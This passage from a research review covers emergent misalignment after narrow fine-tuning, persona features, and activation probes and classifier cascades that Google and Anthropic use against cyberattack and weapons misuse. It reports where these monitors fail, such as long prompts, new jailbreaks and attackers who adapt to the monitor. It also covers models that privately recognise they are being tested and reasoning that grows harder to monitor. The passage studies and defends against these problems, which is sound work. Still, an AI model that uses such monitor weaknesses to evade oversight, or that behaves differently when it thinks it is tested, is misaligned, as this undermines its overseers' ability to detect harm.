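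Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked, a result that Truong (2026) cites in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*. The peak is therefore a poor indicator of when behaviour changes. It might serve as a warning, but only if researchers can tell it apart from harmless peaks.

These order parameters describe a transition without explaining it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends an order parameter that differs from the metric being explained and is connected to the mechanism. A judge's rating of alignment does not meet this standard, but a feature inside the model might.

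### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had grown most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

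They propose that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad training examples more probable, which lowers the loss, but also brings out the character's other behaviour. This could explain why a single added direction is enough to cause misalignment, because the adapter would only have to activate a character the model had already learned.

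Later work supports part of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play in several models, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked the features that control misalignment during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment, but it returned when training went on for long enough.

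The toxic persona feature can also reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it rises earlier within a run. The researchers had also selected the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features only by their change on the fine-tuning data, it was still in the top 100, but they needed tests for a known kind of bad behaviour to pick it out.

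### Why a small adapter makes the search easier

Fine-tuning only an adapter avoids several difficulties of studying pretraining. The rest of the model is frozen, so any change in behaviour has to start in the adapter. In Pythia-1B's pretraining, by contrast, most of the change in a component's Fisher trace came from other parts of the network. Fine-tuning runs are also short enough to repeat and to save every few steps, whereas a transition can fall between Pythia's public checkpoints. The fine-tuning dataset is narrow, while in pretraining many skills develop at once and their transitions overlap.

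But researchers choose where the adapter goes, so finding the change there shows that one direction is sufficient, not that unrestricted training would use it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared adapter training with full fine-tuning, using insecure code and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Adapter training caused broad misalignment and moved activations towards a known misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning did not cause broad misalignment, and it moved activations slightly away from that direction. Full fine-tuning has caused emergent misalignment with other data, such as bad medical advice, so the result may depend on the dataset.

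### Forecasts and after-the-fact fits

Barez and colleagues cite persona features and signals from before fine-tuning as ways to predict the outcome of fine-tuning. Studies that make such predictions differ in when the signal is available and in which outcomes the researchers held out when fitting their predictors.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored runs in progress. They found directions for seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, in four models with seven to nine billion weights. Every ten steps, they measured how far the activations had moved along each direction. They fitted a formula for the misalignment rate on four datasets, then tested it on three others. The formula ranked a dangerous checkpoint, with more than 6% misaligned answers, above a safe one 98.9% of the time. This figure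 somewhat overstates the monitor's performance because well over half of the safe checkpoints came from a dataset of number sequences that barely affected the models. The monitor flagged 20 of 24 dangerous runs no later than the behavioural test did, but its median lead time was zero steps, so it is more a low-compute substitute for repeated testing than a forecast.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation. The researchers fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. The result helps explain which questions get misaligned answers, but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

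*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real forecast. A language model rates how strongly and how broadly the fine-tuning dataset encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often each kind of failure appeared in earlier runs and how often the target model already chooses bad answers. The researchers fitted the statistical model on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. It ranked a case where a failure emerged above one where it did not 80% of the time, and it was right on about 70% of a balanced set of cases. Leading language models, when asked directly, ranked such pairs correctly only 48% to 65% of the time.

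| Study | Signal | When it is available | What the researchers held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Toxic persona feature | After fine-tuning | No separate test of forecasts |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Movement along seven trait directions | During fine-tuning | Three datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations on test questions | Before fine-tuning | Some of the questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings of the dataset, past failure rates and the model's initial answers | Before fine-tuning | Datasets and stronger models |

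Chen and colleagues measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. When they removed the training examples that their method flagged in a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on these questions but showed little benefit in an audit of open-ended conversations. Their method relies mainly on reading the data and uses none of the model's internal activations. It forecasts whether a failure will emerge but not at which training step, and nobody has forecast that step from the LLC either.

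## Probes and training records in commercial models

Companies have adopted probes in commercial products more than any other method for reading a network's internals. A probe requires only the finished model and some labelled examples, and it reads activations that the model already computes. Studying phase transitions requires a series of checkpoints from the training run, which companies do not publish for their leading models.

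### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they often resemble legitimate requests for help defending a system. The probes use only activations from the user's input, taken at one layer near the middle of the model. Google used the paper's findings when it deployed probes in Gemini products.

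The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every prompt. A second model about as capable as the first can double the cost of running the product. In the study, the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors.

A probe scores every token, so it needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. An average works on short prompts, but in a very long one a few relevant tokens hardly change it. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, about 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens will trigger an alarm, but so will 59% of those with 900,000 tokens. One probe that used the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

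For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single stray token, while a sustained passage still produces a high score.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
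|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe with a plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

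The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when the probe misses many attacks. Training on long prompts also fixed the length problem, but it required 22 times the resources. The selected probe learned only from short prompts.

Results on other unfamiliar inputs were mixed. On known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), the selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Flash missed 8.7%. On new attacks generated by another language model, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. They report a weighted error of 2.50% for one of their probes, higher than Flash's or Pro's, yet write that this probe outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide enough that the probe and the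 two models can fairly be called "comparable".

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack. Out of a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

A cascade reduces this problem. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. A cascade could also outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The ranking is uncertain here too, because most of the confidence intervals overlap.

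### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of the model at every token as it writes its answer. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the cascade clears the exchange. Otherwise, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange, and the cascade decides whether to block it from a combined score of 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

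Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange partway through. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction, and ordinary training would raise the probe's scores on all such introductions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each token by the exponential of the averaged score. A token with an averaged score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Low scores on a harmless introduction then add almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

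The probe itself adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many. The whole system, including the second stage, uses 3.5% of the computation of their previous generation of classifiers.

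In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this refusal rate with the 0.38% published for an earlier system. But they also report 0.036% for a cascade without a probe, so the probe's advantage was lower compute use, not fewer refusals.

The evidence that the new system improved security is also limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability. In the cascade without a probe, they had found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 1.7, so finding only one could easily be chance. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

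The probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's and classifier's errors also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with the classifier works well.

Cunningham and colleagues cut the inputs for these tests to 20,000 tokens, so the results do not show how Anthropic's probe handles prompts as long as Google's. In Google's tests, a simpler linear probe with a similar running average flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. That result is a reason to test Anthropic's probe on long inputs, but it does not estimate that probe's error rate, because the two probes had different training and different targets.

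Anthropic has also tested a monitor that relies on Claude's own assessments instead of a probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, telling it to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures don't account for harm that the stronger classifier missed. Self-assessment also depends on the model reporting honestly, whereas a probe doesn't use the model's own report.

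### How probes change with scale

A company that releases a new model has to train new probes, and until recently it could not tell in advance how good they would be. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 open models with up to 72 billion weights. They used up to a million labelled examples for each of six properties, including false statements, sycophancy and harmful requests. The examples came in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic alone. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example below a random negative one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

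With a million labels, the error on false statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. If N is the number of weights in billions, the error is roughly

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

so each doubling of the model's size removes about 14% of the error. With only D labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with seven billion weights, the first formula gives 0.098. The second gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, so more labels would barely reduce it.

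Wu and Wei fitted these laws to the smaller models in each family and recorded a prediction of each larger model's error before measuring it. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

The laws' constants differ between model families, which limits how well the laws generalize. Doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. If these rates continued for ten doublings, the error would fall to 6% of its starting value in Qwen3.5 and 48% in Ministral-3. Some of the improvement on false statements may come from larger models having learned more facts, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't distinguish true statements about it from false ones. Still, detection became easier with size in every family tested, while sampling weights for the LLC has become harder.

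### Detecting a property without explaining it

A probe can be a good monitor even if nobody knows what the model does with the information. Anthropic trained its probe on scores that another classifier had given to whole exchanges, so the probe predicts that classifier's scores from Claude's activations. It may detect a representation of harm that Claude uses when deciding how to answer, or only features of the topic and wording. Either is enough for monitoring as long as the correlation holds. To learn why Claude gave an answer, researchers would have to change the probed information and see whether the answer changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

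Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult to produce, and translating activations into text has been more tractable.

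The other reasons are more urgent. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

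*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

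This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true. In principle, the two copies could use phrases to encode information that differs from what a person would understand by them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

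Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Readouts of this kind can leave the effect on behaviour uncertain. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that internal readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Estimating that would take an intervention, such as suppressing the awareness and repeating the test.

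Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with progress measured empirically.

Some researchers think a fuller explanation is more achievable than these decisions suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field came to believe, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing ones. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neurons' positive or negative sides had one main job, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on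 what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to also does not by itself explain how the neurons work together.

### What a transition study would need

Much of the work on transitions in larger language models has been possible only because EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, along with the order of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes similar records for its OLMo models. Its OLMo 3 release, with models of 7 and 32 billion weights, includes checkpoints from pretraining and the later stages of training. OLMo is therefore better for studying how fine-tuning changes the structure formed in pretraining, while Pythia has more model sizes trained on the same text.

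Outsiders have neither the checkpoints nor the final weights of the leading closed models. Companies have strong reasons not to share late checkpoints, because each one is a nearly complete copy of a valuable and possibly dangerous model. A large company could easily afford to store them. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so 154 checkpoints would take up about 300 terabytes.

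A company could study its own checkpoints, but the measurements would be expensive. Baker and colleagues spent $5,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, measuring all 154 would cost about $770,000, and the leading commercial models are far larger. More computation also might not fix the sampling problems that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B.

Commercial training also has several stages. A model first learns to predict text, then usually learns from example answers, and then from rewards. Each stage has its own data and loss, so no single loss landscape covers the whole run. The same weights can have a different LLC in each stage because the LLC depends on the loss. In the reward stage, researchers might use regret instead of a loss, as Elliott and colleagues did, but nobody can calculate regret exactly for open-ended conversations.

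Finally, researchers would have little to compare the results with. Pythia-1B is the largest model in which anyone has compared LLC estimates with a circuit found by interventions. The agreement in that model depended heavily on the text and the units. If the LLC curve of a commercial model changed direction, the change could reflect a new mechanism, growth in the weights or a problem with the sampler. Researchers would struggle to tell which without a known circuit that forms at the same time.

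### Resolution's case for a larger effort

Several researchers who developed these methods have decided they need a much larger organisation. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, the nonprofit that has led the application of singular learning theory to AI safety, launched Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Murfet and Hoogland from Timaeus. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution later received a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

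Part of the motivation for singular learning theory research is that monitoring cannot answer its main question, which is how training shapes a model's later behaviour. Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that two models can behave identically on the training data and differently once people use them. Hoogland compares the situation to the early steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error until boilers began to explode. Safety valves and pressure tests helped, but a theory of heat came only later. In this analogy, production monitors are the valves, and singular learning theory attempts to supply the missing theory by relating the choice of data to the structure a model learns, and so to its later behaviour.

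Resolution argues for working at scale partly because no small nonprofit with a theoretical focus has yet changed how companies train their leading models. It adds that a large nonprofit can share the cost of engineering, security and computing between many projects, and that its researchers can exchange ideas more often. Separate groups that exchange results every six months would get only six rounds if superintelligence arrives in three years.

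They also expect different theories to complement one another. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but it does not determine what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, might help determine that.

The plan depends on AI doing much of the research. The founders argue that theory makes automation safer because a proof and an experiment can each expose errors the other would miss. But they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not deliberately deceptive. In their view, models cannot yet judge which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing as well as the best human researchers can. Mistakes in work that relies on such judgement can be very hard to catch.

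They also doubt that they will always have access to the best models. AI companies may keep their strongest models private for long periods, and may refuse to share them with an organisation with weak security. Some may be unable to share a model if others have a say in who gets access.

The grant can pay for more sampling and for careful work on open models, which would help with the cost of measurements and the shortage of known circuits. It does not solve the lack of training records, because Resolution plans no large training runs of its own. The founders acknowledge that joining an AI company would have made access much easier. They stayed independent partly to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles, and partly because they expect urgent short-term work at a company would crowd out the theory.
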